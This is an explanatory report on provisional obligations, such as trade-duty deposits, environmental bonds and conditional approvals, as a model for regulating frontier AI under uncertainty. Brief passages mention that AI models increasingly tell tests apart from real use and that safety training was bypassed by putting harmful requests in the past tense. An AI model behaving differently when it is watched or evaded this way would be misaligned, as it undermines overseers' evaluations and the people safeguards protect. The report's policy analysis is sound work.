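# Provisional obligations pending later review as a model for regulating uncertain AI risks

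## What is a provisional obligation, and why consider one for AI?

A provisional obligation is a duty, charge or limit that an authority imposes before it has established the facts and intends to review when better evidence arrives. Several branches of law use them. Customs authorities take deposits on some imports at an estimated rate of duty and correct the amount afterwards, environmental regulators hold bonds against damage that may never happen, and medicines agencies let companies sell certain drugs on early evidence while further trials run. Provisional obligations are relevant to AI policy because companies release powerful systems before anyone can fully measure their risks, and restrictions on particular models in 2025 and 2026 have made the question practical.

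The systems in question are frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. They can write text and code, answer medical questions and operate software, whereas older systems usually did one job. Regulators who set rules for such a model at release have little evidence beyond laboratory tests, many of them run by the developer, but if they wait to see what happens in use, millions of people may already have access to the model by the time they learn of a danger.

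### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that policymakers often have to decide how to treat a new technology while the science on its benefits and dangers is still weak. Early rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary and then become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the dilemma does not by itself favour early regulation.

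More effort before release would only partly fix the delay in evidence. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests and how it behaves in the world. In one experiment they cite, language models given extra training to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable versions. A study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting also found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong test scores. Neither study concerns catastrophic harm, but both support the claim that a model can pass the available tests and still fail in ways that appear only in use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use,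 which makes the tests less trustworthy.

Risk can also change after release, because users and other companies change what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that users had improved language models' performance by asking them to reason step by step, and that, years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many of the consequential harms emerge only after other firms have built it into applications and deployed them at scale. It describes monitoring after release as fragmented and largely voluntary.

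The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, whereas a major statute typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Even the assessors have trouble keeping up. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published an early update because, as they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, one report a year could not capture the pace of change. Waiting also does not produce evidence by itself, because much of what developers know about a model's training data, the safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests stays inside the company.

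Under a provisional obligation, an authority acts on the evidence it has and commits to decide again on terms it states in advance. Someone still bears the burden of the uncertainty during the interim period between the two decisions. If the authority never makes the second decision, the obligation has all the faults of any rule made early. A good deal therefore depends on its initial design.

### The eight parts

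A fully specified provisional obligation has eight parts:

- The trigger is the event or finding that brings the obligation into force.
- The interim burden is whatever the regulated party must pay, do or refrain from doing in the meantime.
- The clock sets the length of the interim period, or at least a date by which review must begin.
- The duty to produce evidence falls on whoever must supply the missing facts.
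- The reviewer is the person or body that weighs those facts.
- The final determination is the reviewer's later decision, which confirms, changes or ends the provisional obligation.
- The settlement is the correction that follows, such as a refund, an extra charge, a released bond or a lifted limit. Another name for it is a true-up.
- The default rule governs what happens if the deadline passes without the evidence or the decision.

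The security deposit on a rented flat in California has all of these elements. The trigger is the start of the tenancy, when the landlord cannot know whether the tenant will damage the place. The interim burden is that the tenant goes without the money during the tenancy. According to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, the landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the deposit, either in full or less deductions, with an itemised statement explaining any deductions. That sets the clock and puts the duty to produce evidence on the landlord. The landlord is also the first reviewer, and a court takes over if the tenant contests the result. The itemised statement or the court's judgment is the final determination, and payment of the balance is the settlement. Under the default rule, a landlord who misses the deadline forfeits the right to withhold anything,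 according to Terms.Law's *The 21-Day Deadline is Absolute*, a guide on a California attorney's website.

In England, by contrast, the deposit scheme reviews disputes through a free service, according to the official guidance, *Tenancy deposit protection*. Both sides must agree to use the service, and its decision is final. The landlord still has to make the case. The Deposit Protection Service, one of the approved schemes, says the tenant "has no obligation to prove their position". The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because whoever carries it loses if nobody can show what happened.

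Public law often supplies only some of the eight parts. One example is Article 7 of the *General Food Law*, the British version of a European Union regulation. Its trigger is an assessment of the available information that identifies a possible harm to health while scientific uncertainty persists. Authorities may then adopt provisional measures "pending further scientific information", provided that the measures are proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of health protection requires. The clock is looser, since review must come within a "reasonable period of time" that depends on the nature of the risk and the type of information still missing. The article requires no one to supply that information, and it has no default rule or settlement.

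The European Commission addressed two of those omissions in its February 2000 guidelines on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible danger before science has established how large it is. Under the guidelines, measures should in effect continue by default while the data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk remains too high to impose on society. A measure may also assign the burden of producing the scientific evidence. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually demonstrate that a product is dangerous, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. Under a precautionary measure, the authority may instead require the producer to prove the absence of danger, but it must decide this case by case.

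### Charge, permission and restriction

Provisional obligations take three forms, and the practical difference between them is who pays for not knowing.

Under a provisional charge, a firm can go ahead with an activity but must hand over money or a guarantee until the amount it owes is settled. Provisional trade duties and environmental bonds work this way. The firm bears the cost of uncertainty, since it loses the use of its money or pays for the guarantee even if the final determination clears it. But others bear the rest of the harm if the estimate was too low and the firm cannot pay the difference, or if money cannot fully repair the harm, as with damage to people's health.

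A provisional permission, such as a conditional drug approval, lets a firm sell a product now and supply the full evidence for it later. Users and anyone else the product affects bear most of the uncertainty, because they are exposed to the risk while the evidence is incomplete. They also get the benefit sooner, which may be what matters most to a dying patient. The firm risks losing the permission if the later evidence is disappointing. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a similar approach for medical tools built on language models, in which regulators would ask less of a product while trials show no bad outcomes and would reinstate restrictions if harm appeared after sale.

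A provisional restriction, by contrast, stops the activity now, and the ban is reviewed later. The producer loses sales, and would-be users lose a product that may prove harmless. Article 7 of the food law is an example. When a danger shows only in use, a complete ban on use also cuts off the evidence needed to tell whether the product is safe. A partial restriction that lets a small group continue keeps some evidence coming. This makes it partly a provisional permission, and real schemes often mix the two forms in this way.

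### Devices that look similar

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It doesn't require anyone to produce evidence, and when the law lapses, there is no correction for the years in which it applied. A provisional obligation may include a sunset clause as its default rule, but many laws with sunset clauses are provisional only in having an end date.

A regulatory sandbox is a constrained environment in which firms can test a new product under fewer requirements than usual. One example is the AI Airlock, run by the UK's medicines regulator. Like provisional obligations, sandboxes generate evidence, but they relax the rules for a trial rather than place an obligation on a product already going to market. The trial can also end without a decision about the product.

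Ordinary licensing requires proof of safety before a regulator gives permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate" for AI, at which regulators could eventually authorise the deployment of a high-risk model on the basis of independent tests, or demand more testing and protective measures. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which draws on American regulation of aviation, drugs and nuclear power, would require developers to present a safety case even earlier, before development begins. In a safety case, the developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Licensing is attractive because the public is not exposed to the risk until the regulator is satisfied. Its weakness for frontier models is the evaluation gap, because the regulator must make the main decision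 using evidence that predicts real behaviour poorly. The boundary between ordinary and provisional permission is not perfectly sharp, since drug licensing also includes safety monitoring after sale. A provisional permission, however, remains open until further evidence confirms or ends it.

Liability requires no forecast, because a court makes the responsible party pay only after harm has occurred. This is an advantage when forecasts are bad. For AI, however, Bengio and colleagues note that harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A provisional charge secures the money in advance, and a provisional restriction takes effect before any harm occurs. A legal system can use liability alongside either of them.

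### Frontier models and the ways of releasing them

The usual definition of a frontier model, quoted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), shifts with time because it covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues had instead defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using the model as the unit of regulation at all. A threshold set at today's frontier soon covers a wide range of ordinary models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply, and developers change their models almost weekly. In a provisional scheme, the moving frontier makes the trigger hard to write, and the frequent changes mean that the model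 on sale at the time of the final determination may differ from the one under review.

Safeguards are measures around a model that block or detect dangerous use, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and limits on access. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards suit provisional treatment fairly well, since a developer can tighten them quickly and relax them again. But people can get around them, and researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

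Limited release means giving a model to selected users before, or instead of, the public. Ziosi and colleagues list gradual, gated and hosted forms. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and users reach it over the internet. Limited release exposes fewer people to the risk while evidence builds up, and the developer can widen or withdraw access in response.

A developer loses that control by publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that it learns in training and that determine its output, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines. Researchers and poorly funded users benefit greatly, since they can study a model they could never afford to train, adapt it to a neglected language or keep sensitive data in-house. However, anyone can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hosting sites can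 delete the files, but people who have already downloaded them can pass them on. Even a limited release can end this way if it includes the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and Anderljung and colleagues record that within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. A regulator whose final determination went against such a model could penalise the developer or restrict its next release, but could not take the model back.

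## How do provisional trade duties work, and what happens when the final rate is set?

Governments have used provisional charges on unfairly priced imports for decades. Because the estimated and final duty rates are both numbers, it is fairly easy to see how far apart they were and who paid the difference. In the United States, often nobody paid it, and by 2019 customs had billions of dollars in unpaid bills from importers whose first payments had been too small.

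### Dumping, subsidies and the complaint

A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually the price in the company's home market. The dumping margin is that shortfall as a percentage of the export price. A manufacturer that sells a pump for $120 at home and exports it for $100 has a dumping margin of 20%. If the company sells too little at home for a fair comparison, officials can use its price in a third country, or add up production costs, overheads and a reasonable profit. They also adjust for differences in taxes, quantities and terms of sale. This takes months of work on the exporter's accounts, so customs officers cannot do it at the border.

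A subsidy case concerns a foreign government's support for the exporter and follows much the same steps as a dumping case. The duty that offsets the support is called a countervailing duty. Neither kind of case requires bad intent, since a firm may charge less abroad for ordinary commercial reasons. But the imports must cause or threaten "material injury" to the domestic industry that makes the same product.

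The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, better known as the Anti-Dumping Agreement, sets the common rules for dumping cases. A case normally starts with a written complaint from domestic producers, which must include evidence of dumping, injury and a causal link between the two. The producers in favour must account for more than half the output of those who take a side, and for at least 25% of all domestic output. Officials must drop the case if the dumping margin is below 2% or the volume of dumped imports is negligible, which normally means less than 3% of the country's imports of the product.

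### The provisional duty and its limits

An authority can impose a provisional measure only after it has opened an investigation, given the parties a chance to comment, and made a preliminary finding of dumping and injury. It must also judge that the measure is necessary to prevent injury during the investigation. Article 7 of the agreement rules out provisional measures in the first 60 days of the investigation. The measure may be a duty, but Article 7 states a preference for a cash deposit or a bond, and the amount cannot exceed the estimated dumping margin.

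The measure normally lasts no more than four months. Exporters with a significant share of the trade can ask for up to six, for instance to get more time to make their case. If the authority is examining whether a duty smaller than the margin would be enough to remove the injury, the limits become six and nine months. Investigations should finish within a year and can never take more than 18 months, so a provisional duty can expire before the investigation ends. For example, if an authority started a four-month duty on day 60 and took a full year over the case, there would be no provisional protection for about the last six months.

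Exporters supply much of the evidence. They have at least 30 days to answer a detailed questionnaire, and officials can visit them to check the answers unless the exporter or its government objects. If a company refuses to cooperate, the authority may base its decision on "the facts available", which can include the complainants' figures. This gives exporters a reason to cooperate, since refusing could lead to a higher rate.

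Under Article 10, if the final finding is negative, the authority must promptly refund cash deposits and release bonds. If the final duty is lower than the provisional one, the authority must return the difference, but if it is higher, the authority cannot collect the difference for the provisional period. Importers can therefore price their goods knowing that the provisional rate is the most they will owe for that period, and the importing country bears any shortfall. If the authority finds only a threat of injury, it usually cannot keep even the provisional amount, unless the provisional measure prevented actual injury.

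Duties apply only from the provisional decision onwards, with one exception. An authority can impose duties on goods imported up to 90 days before that decision, but not before the investigation opened, if a rush of dumped imports is likely to seriously undermine the duty. It must also show a history of injurious dumping, or that the importer knew or should have known about the dumping and the likely injury. Without this exception, an importer could avoid the duty by stocking up as soon as it heard of a complaint.

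### Fixed rates in Europe, annual reviews in the United States

The European Union (EU) sets its final duty prospectively, so the rate from the investigation applies to future shipments until a review changes it. While a provisional duty is in force, the importer must provide a guarantee before customs will release the goods. Under the EU rule that British law preserves as *Article 10 Retroactivity* (2020), the European Commission decides what to do with the provisional duty when the facts finally show dumping and injury, even if it does not impose a lasting duty. Once a final duty is set, importers know what they owe on the day the goods arrive. If the exporter has since narrowed its dumping margin, the importer can apply for a refund of the excess, but must supply the evidence. Under the WTO agreement, a decision on the refund should normally take no more than 12 months.

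In the United States, the duty rate set by an investigation is only an estimate. *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how two agencies jointly investigate imports. The Department of Commerce calculates the rate, and the US International Trade Commission decides whether the imports injure an American industry. If both find against the imports, Commerce issues an order, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects a cash deposit on each shipment at the estimated rate. Around each anniversary of the order, interested parties can ask Commerce to review the past year's sales. Commerce then calculates the final rate for those sales, and CBP refunds the importer or bills it for the difference.

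If nobody requests a review, the deposit rate becomes the final rate (PolicyRisk, *Importers, Grab Your Chance to Contest Trade Duties Now*, 2025). This default avoids investigations that no party thinks are worth the trouble. It may also explain some of the cases in which the estimated and final rates are identical.

Suppose an importer brings in goods worth $1 million and the estimated rate is 20%, so it pays $200,000 or posts security for that amount. The authorities later find that the true margin was 12%, or perhaps 30%. What the importer finally owes depends on the country and on whether the goods arrived before or after the investigation ended.

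| When the goods arrived | True margin of 12% | True margin of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| During the provisional period, EU or US | Importer owes $120,000 and recovers $80,000 | Importer owes $200,000 and nothing more |
| After the EU set a fixed duty of 20% | Importer pays $200,000 and can apply for $80,000 back | Importer pays $200,000, and a review may raise the rate for later shipments |
| After a US order with a 20% deposit | Importer receives $80,000 plus interest | Importer receives a bill for $100,000 plus interest |

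The WTO ceiling also protects American importers during the provisional period, but not after the order. Interest on countervailing duties runs from the date the deposit was due until the final assessment, according to a CBP instruction to its officers. At an illustrative 6% simple annual interest, a wait of two and a half years would increase the $100,000 bill to $115,000 and the $80,000 refund to $92,000.

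Many importers would prefer Europe's prospective system. Under the American one, they owe extra duty if the margin widens, even though they have little control over what their suppliers charge customers at home. In 2010, after Congress asked for a comparison of the two systems, the Trade Remedy Reform Action Coalition, a lobby for importers, argued that a prospective system could protect American industry at least as well while making supply chains more predictable. The main argument for retrospective assessment is accuracy, since the final duty reflects actual sales. The United States kept its system, and in 2019 Commerce told GAO that the country was the only major user of these duties to assess them retrospectively.

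### How traders respond before the final rate

Imports can fall before any final duty is set. In *Measuring Industry-Specific Protection* (1994), Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak studied American manufacturing industries of the early 1980s and separated the effect of an investigation from that of the duty that might follow. They estimated that imports fell during the investigation by about half as much as they would have if a duty had applied from the start. They also found signs that some industries filed complaints to get the investigation rather than the duty. These effects are hard to estimate because producers tend to complain after imports have risen, and some of the later fall might have happened anyway. The result is still plausible, because buyers placing next year's orders have to allow for a duty whose rate is not yet known.

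In 2017 Boeing complained about its rival Bombardier's sale of 75 CSeries jets to Delta Air Lines, and in preliminary findings that autumn the US Commerce Department put the combined duties at about 300%. In October Bombardier agreed to hand control of the CSeries programme to Airbus. The International Trade Commission found no injury to American industry in January 2018, so the duties never took effect, but the finding could not reverse the Airbus deal. The duties were probably not the only reason for the deal, since the programme had been in financial trouble before the complaint.

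Annual reviews give exporters a reason to change their prices. If the pump manufacturer raises its export price from $100 to $110 and still charges $120 at home, its margin falls from 20% to about 9%. The American buyer pays more either way, but the extra $10 now goes to the manufacturer instead of the US Treasury. Bruce Blonigen and Jee-Hyeong Park modelled this choice in *Dynamic Pricing in the Presence of Antidumping Policy* (2004) and compared the predictions with American duty rates from 1980 to 1995. In their model, a firm that thought enforcement unlikely dumps heavily at first, then narrows its margin once it faces a duty, so its rate falls in later reviews. A firm that expected enforcement has already taken the risk into account and has less reason to change. The data fitted these predictions. For the domestic industry, higher import prices are arguably the purpose of the duty, so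 a falling rate may mean the duty is working.

Importers can also respond by buying early. In the United States, the conditions that allow a retroactive duty are called "critical circumstances". Commerce made a final finding of critical circumstances for ferrosilicon, an alloy used in steelmaking, from Russia, with a deposit rate of 283.27%, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. At that rate, a buyer would save nearly three times the value of the goods by importing them before the duty applied. Because of the 90-day limit, anyone who stocked up earlier still avoids the duty.

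### Bills that nobody pays

The largest documented failure of the American system is in collection. GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2019) examined duties from fiscal years 2001 to 2018 as they stood in May 2019. Customs had collected about $19 billion in initial deposits and issued some 544,000 further bills because final rates had come in higher. Importers had paid about 480,000 of these bills, or nearly nine in ten, but the unpaid bills were larger on average. Customs had collected $1.6 billion on the further bills, about a quarter of the money due, and was still owed $4.5 billion, including interest.

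The uncollected total had been growing for years. It was over $613 million as of September 2007 (GAO 2008) and more than $1 billion by the time of GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2011). By May 2015 it was about $2.3 billion, and GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2016) reported that customs did not expect to collect most of it. All these totals start from fiscal year 2001, so the later ones include older debts.

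Uncollected duties do not seem to result from systematically low deposits. GAO's 2016 work found that the final duty was higher than the deposit 18% of the time, lower 19% and the same 63%. When the deposit is too high, customs refunds the difference. When it is too low, customs has to find the importer and get it to pay the rest, on average about two and a half years after the goods arrived. One entry in ten took five and a half years or longer. By then the importer may have no assets, or customs may have no working address for it. A firm that cannot pay everything it owes is called judgment-proof, and a large bill does little to change its behaviour.

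On the unpaid bills GAO examined, the final rate averaged 198% above the deposit rate, which would turn a 20% deposit rate into a final rate of almost 60%. The median increase was 81%. A firm that has already sold the goods at a price based on the deposit may be unable to pay the difference. In 2019, 20 importers owed about 43% of the unpaid amount, which suggests that customs could prevent a good deal of unpaid debt by requiring more security from a small number of firms.

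Customs has been trying to predict which importers will end up with overdue bills, using statistical models based on factors such as the type of goods, their country of origin and whether the importer was foreign. In one test, a model using data from 2007 to 2015 could have predicted more than 95% of the importers that went on to have overdue bills in 2016 and 2017. GAO does not report how many reliable importers the model would have flagged by mistake, which matters to firms that would have to buy larger bonds. Importers on the agency's advisory committee objected that the proposed formula would make them pay for more insurance than the risk justified.

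The government can also lose money through its own delays. Once Commerce has sent its instructions, customs has six months to complete the final assessment. If it misses the deadline, the entry is legally settled at the rate the importer originally paid. This rule protects importers from waiting indefinitely, but when customs misses the deadline by mistake and the final rate is higher, the Treasury loses the difference. GAO found in 2016 that customs had not systematically collected the data it needed to see how often such mistakes happened.

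Some importers never pay the right deposit. Customs investigations under the Enforce and Protect Act, a law against evasion, uncovered more than $1 billion in additional duties owed in a record year, according to HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion*. In July 2026 customs found evasion on steel threaded rod from India, in a case that began with an allegation from Commerce against 14 importers. The importers had claimed a zero rate, according to Commerce's International Trade Administration. Company-specific rates are fairer to exporters that do not dump, but they create an incentive to use the identity of an exporter with a lower rate.

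### Refunds that take years

Importers can also wait a long time for refunds. In 2016 Marubeni imported four shipments of steel sheet from Japan without paying the deposits. It told customs about the mistake the following year and paid more than $570,000. After two reviews the actual rate was lower than the deposit rate, but Marubeni received no refund. It sued in January 2023, and that September customs agreed to pay over $490,000, according to Trade Law Daily's *CBP to Pay Over 490K to Settle Case* (2023).

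The WTO agreement calls for refunds within 90 days of the final decision, but they may take longer while a case is in court. A company that imported Chinese wood flooring in December 2017 might have expected to know its duty by 2020. In November 2023, the Department of Commerce was still changing the rates for that year's imports because a court had just upheld a revised calculation. The same month, it amended its original finding on some Chinese hardwood plywood, which allowed importers to request refunds of deposits dating back to June 2017, according to a CBP message. Court review makes the final determination more accurate, and without it importers would have little protection against careless officials. But it can also prolong the interim period so much that some of the companies involved close before it ends.

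### Who gets the money

In 2000 Congress passed the Continued Dumping and Subsidy Offset Act, known as the Byrd Amendment after its sponsor, Senator Robert Byrd. It required customs to pay the duties it collected to affected domestic producers who filed a claim each year. To qualify, a company generally had to have supported the original complaint. Customs paid out $3.6 billion to steel manufacturers, shrimp farmers, honey producers and others, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *After nearly 20 years Byrd Amendment process starts to wind down*.

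There is a reasonable case for compensating injured firms, but the law rewarded them twice for one complaint. They gained from the higher price of competing imports and then received the duty itself. This made a high final rate more valuable and complaints more attractive, and it encouraged companies to support complaints they might otherwise have ignored. WTO panels ruled against the law, and by May 2005 the United States faced possible retaliation from its trading partners. The Congressional Research Service (2005) saw little support in Congress for repeal, but Congress repealed the law later that year.

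The repeal left payments in place for goods that entered before October 2007. Customs didn't settle the last 4,900 of those imports until fiscal year 2023, more than 15 years after they arrived, and some of the money was still held up by litigation and debt collection. Customs was again inviting claims in May 2026 (CBP, *Distribution of Continued Dumping and Subsidy Offset to Affected Domestic Producers*, 2026), so companies can still have a claim on deposits long after lawmakers abandon the scheme that created it.

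Governments can also bargain over the deposits. American lumber producers have long argued that Canadian provinces subsidise their sawmills by charging too little for timber from public forests. The United States began collecting deposits on Canadian softwood lumber in 2002, and by 2006 it held about $5 billion. Canada had won several rulings against the duties by then, but further litigation could have taken years. Under the Softwood Lumber Agreement of 2006, the United States returned roughly $4 billion. The other $1 billion stayed in the United States, and half of it went to the American producers behind the complaint. Canadian companies thus gave up about a fifth of their deposits to end the dispute, regardless of what the correct rate was.

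The agreement expired in 2015 and the duties returned in 2017. *U.S. sets tax total for Canadian softwood lumber exports* (Depner, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the BC Lumber Trade Council, a producers' group, put total import taxes on Canadian softwood at almost 35% after Commerce's latest review, down from 45% the year before. That total includes other tariffs besides the reviewed duties. Lumber was also part of wider trade talks that summer, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said Washington had offered to cut lumber tariffs before Canada walked away in August (The Canadian Press, *B.C. forestry leader backs Canada's trade walkout despite possible softwood progress*, 2026). Talks had resumed by early November, but the two governments had no final deal (Murray, *Canada and U.S. revive trade talks but key terms remain unsettled*, 2026).

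## How do environmental bonds work, and when do they fall short?

Before work starts, an environmental bond requires the operator of a mine or a well to lodge enough money, or a good enough guarantee, to cover damage that may never happen. The authority later returns whatever it does not need. If the bond is large enough, the authority does not have to recover a shortfall from the firm, as American customs officers do when they collect a deposit at an estimated rate and the importer, which may no longer exist, turns out to owe more. Many bonds have been far too small, however, and some coal companies' bonds amounted to their own promise to pay.

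### A bond against the worst believable case

Refundable deposits have long encouraged people to return bottles and dispose of waste properly. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, adapted the idea to activities so new that there is no record of their effects. A firm launching one has little reason to look for delayed harm that would fall mostly on other people. Perrings's example of unforeseen harm was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects before doctors recognised the danger. The same concern has since led to proposals that AI developers post bonds.

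In Perrings's scheme, the authority sets the bond W by the formula W = f(E + C) and recalculates it as knowledge improves. E is the expected cost of harm from the familiar parts of the activity, which the authority can estimate from past records. C is the worst loss the authority finds believable from the unfamiliar parts. The bond is zero when E + C is zero and rises with that sum. Suppose an accident would cause 500 in damage. If records show that the chance of it is 2%, it adds about 10 to E, plus an allowance for society's dislike of risk. If nobody can estimate the chance, the whole 500 goes into C.

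The bond gives the firm a reason to pay for research. While the authority holds the bond, the firm loses the interest on it, so at 6% a bond of 500 costs 30 a year. An experiment costing 10 would be worthwhile if it led the authority to cut the bond to 200, since that would save 18 a year. As long as the bond costs more than the firm's expected profit, the firm does better to delay the launch and continue its research, or to abandon the project. The interest on the bonds pays for public research, so the activities that cause the most concern also bring in the most money to study them.

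*A flexible assurance bonding system* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed that a firm get its bond back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the suspected damage had not occurred or would not occur. Otherwise the money would pay for repairing the environment and compensating the people harmed. This shifts the burden of proof from the public to the firm, much as the European Commission's precautionary guidelines allow. Costanza and Perrings also wanted the bond to cover the potential damage in full. Under the 1989 formula, by contrast, a bond could shrink to little more than 10 if research established a 2% chance of an accident, leaving far too little to cover the damage if the accident then happened.

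### Objections to the proposal

A firm that saves money whenever its bond shrinks will prefer reassuring research. Perrings acknowledged this and expected privately funded studies to play down environmental costs. The value of the research incentive therefore depends on how well the authority can check what the firm submits, perhaps by running studies of its own.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991 working paper, published as an article in 1993) draws on labour economists' studies of bonds that workers post against shirking, and identifies moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions as further limits. Moral hazard means that one side can profit from conduct the other cannot easily see or check. An employer may be tempted to allege shirking to keep a worker's bond, and an environmental agency short of funds could exaggerate damage for the same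 reason. A bond sized for the worst case could exclude a small firm that has a worthwhile project but too little cash. Legal rules may also stop an agency from keeping more than the damage it can prove, which would weaken a scheme that puts the burden of proof on the firm.

Cornwell and Costanza (1994) tested a flexible bond with an interactive computer game. A game can show how players respond to a refundable bond, but not whether a small company could raise the money or whether an agency would assess the damage honestly. An independent reviewer would reduce the risk of dishonest assessment. The usual solution for companies short of cash is to have a third party guarantee the bond.

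### Cash, sureties and a company's own promise

With a cash bond, the operator gives the authority money to hold. This is the safest form for the public and the most expensive for the operator. With a surety bond, a third party, usually an insurance company, promises to pay if the operator does not. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, accepts either form, or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. With a self-bond, the regulator accepts only the operator's own promise to pay because its accounts look strong.

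A surety charges the operator a small percentage of the bond each year. If it has to pay the state, it then tries to recover the money from the operator, who still owes it. AssuredPartners' *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, an insurance broker's warning about the strain of higher requirements, gives typical premiums of 2.5% to 3.5% a year, with collateral of 50% to 100% of the bond. On those terms, a $1 million bond would cost $25,000 to $35,000 a year and tie up at least $500,000 in collateral. A small firm may find that little easier than posting cash.

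Collateral also affects how closely the surety examines the operator. A surety that holds collateral for the full bond amount can lose almost nothing, so it has little reason to care how the operator runs its wells. A surety is most useful when some of its own money is at risk.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm that is liable for all the harm it causes still cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows how this changes a firm's behaviour before any accident. A firm with $30,000 in assets loses no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one, so it will take too little care. It may also enter a business that it would avoid if it had to bear the whole risk.

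Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and could cause damage of 500. A precaution costing 3 would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Expected damage would fall from 10 to 5, so society would gain 5 for a cost of 3. But the firm can lose only 100, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss only from 2 to 1, and it would choose not to pay for it.

| Arrangement | Firm's expected cost without the precaution | With it, before paying the 3 | Gain to the firm | Does it take the precaution? |
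|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Deposit of the firm's own 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Cover for 500, with a premium that reflects the precaution | 10 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Cover for 500, with the same premium either way | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |

A deposit from the firm's own assets doesn't change its choice, because the firm has 100 at stake with or without it, but it does stop the owners from paying the money out to themselves before an accident. Cover for the whole 500 changes the choice because an outsider now has to price the damage that the firm could never pay. The premium falls from 10 to 5 if the firm takes the precaution, which more than covers the 3 that the precaution costs. These figures treat the cover as insurance. A surety that could recover the firm's 100 would charge 8 without the precaution and 4 with it, and the firm's own expected loss would fall from 2 to 1,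 so the total gain is again 5.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of compulsory cover. If the insurer cannot see whether a firm has taken the precaution, it cannot reward the firm for doing so, and a fully insured firm then has no financial reason to take care. Shavell's model gives the same result. An insurer can check fairly cheaply whether a safety device is in place, but the quality of staff training is much harder to judge.

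Regulators could instead admit only firms with enough assets to pay for the damage themselves. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) found that this keeps out the firms with the weakest incentives to take care, but also some that ought to operate. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are about $100,000. A firm able and willing to pay $100,000 for the risk should be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude it. When insurers can observe how much care firms take, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement. When they cannot, the asset requirement may be better because it doesn't weaken the incentives of the firms that remain.

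### Evidence from Texas oil and gas

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas made nearly all its oil and gas operators obtain a bond or equivalent security. The legislature passed the law in June 2001. From March 2002, each operator had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, so some firms were covered almost a year before others. The Railroad Commission assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that did not yet need them.

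The bond requirement raised the share of operators leaving the industry in its first year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10%, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Most of the effect was among small operators. About 28% of the smallest fifth left that year, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Output from the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5% when they became subject to the rule, and the same test on adjacent years showed no measurable change.

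Environmental results improved too. Operators leaving the industry abandoned about 0.08 wells per lease they had run before the requirement and about 0.025 afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. These figures compare periods before and after the law, so they are weaker evidence than the staggered comparison of output. As a check, Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such policy change, as a comparison. This confirmed most of the pattern but reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%. Boomhower could not reliably match blowout records to individual firms, so it is unclear how much of that fall came from small operators.

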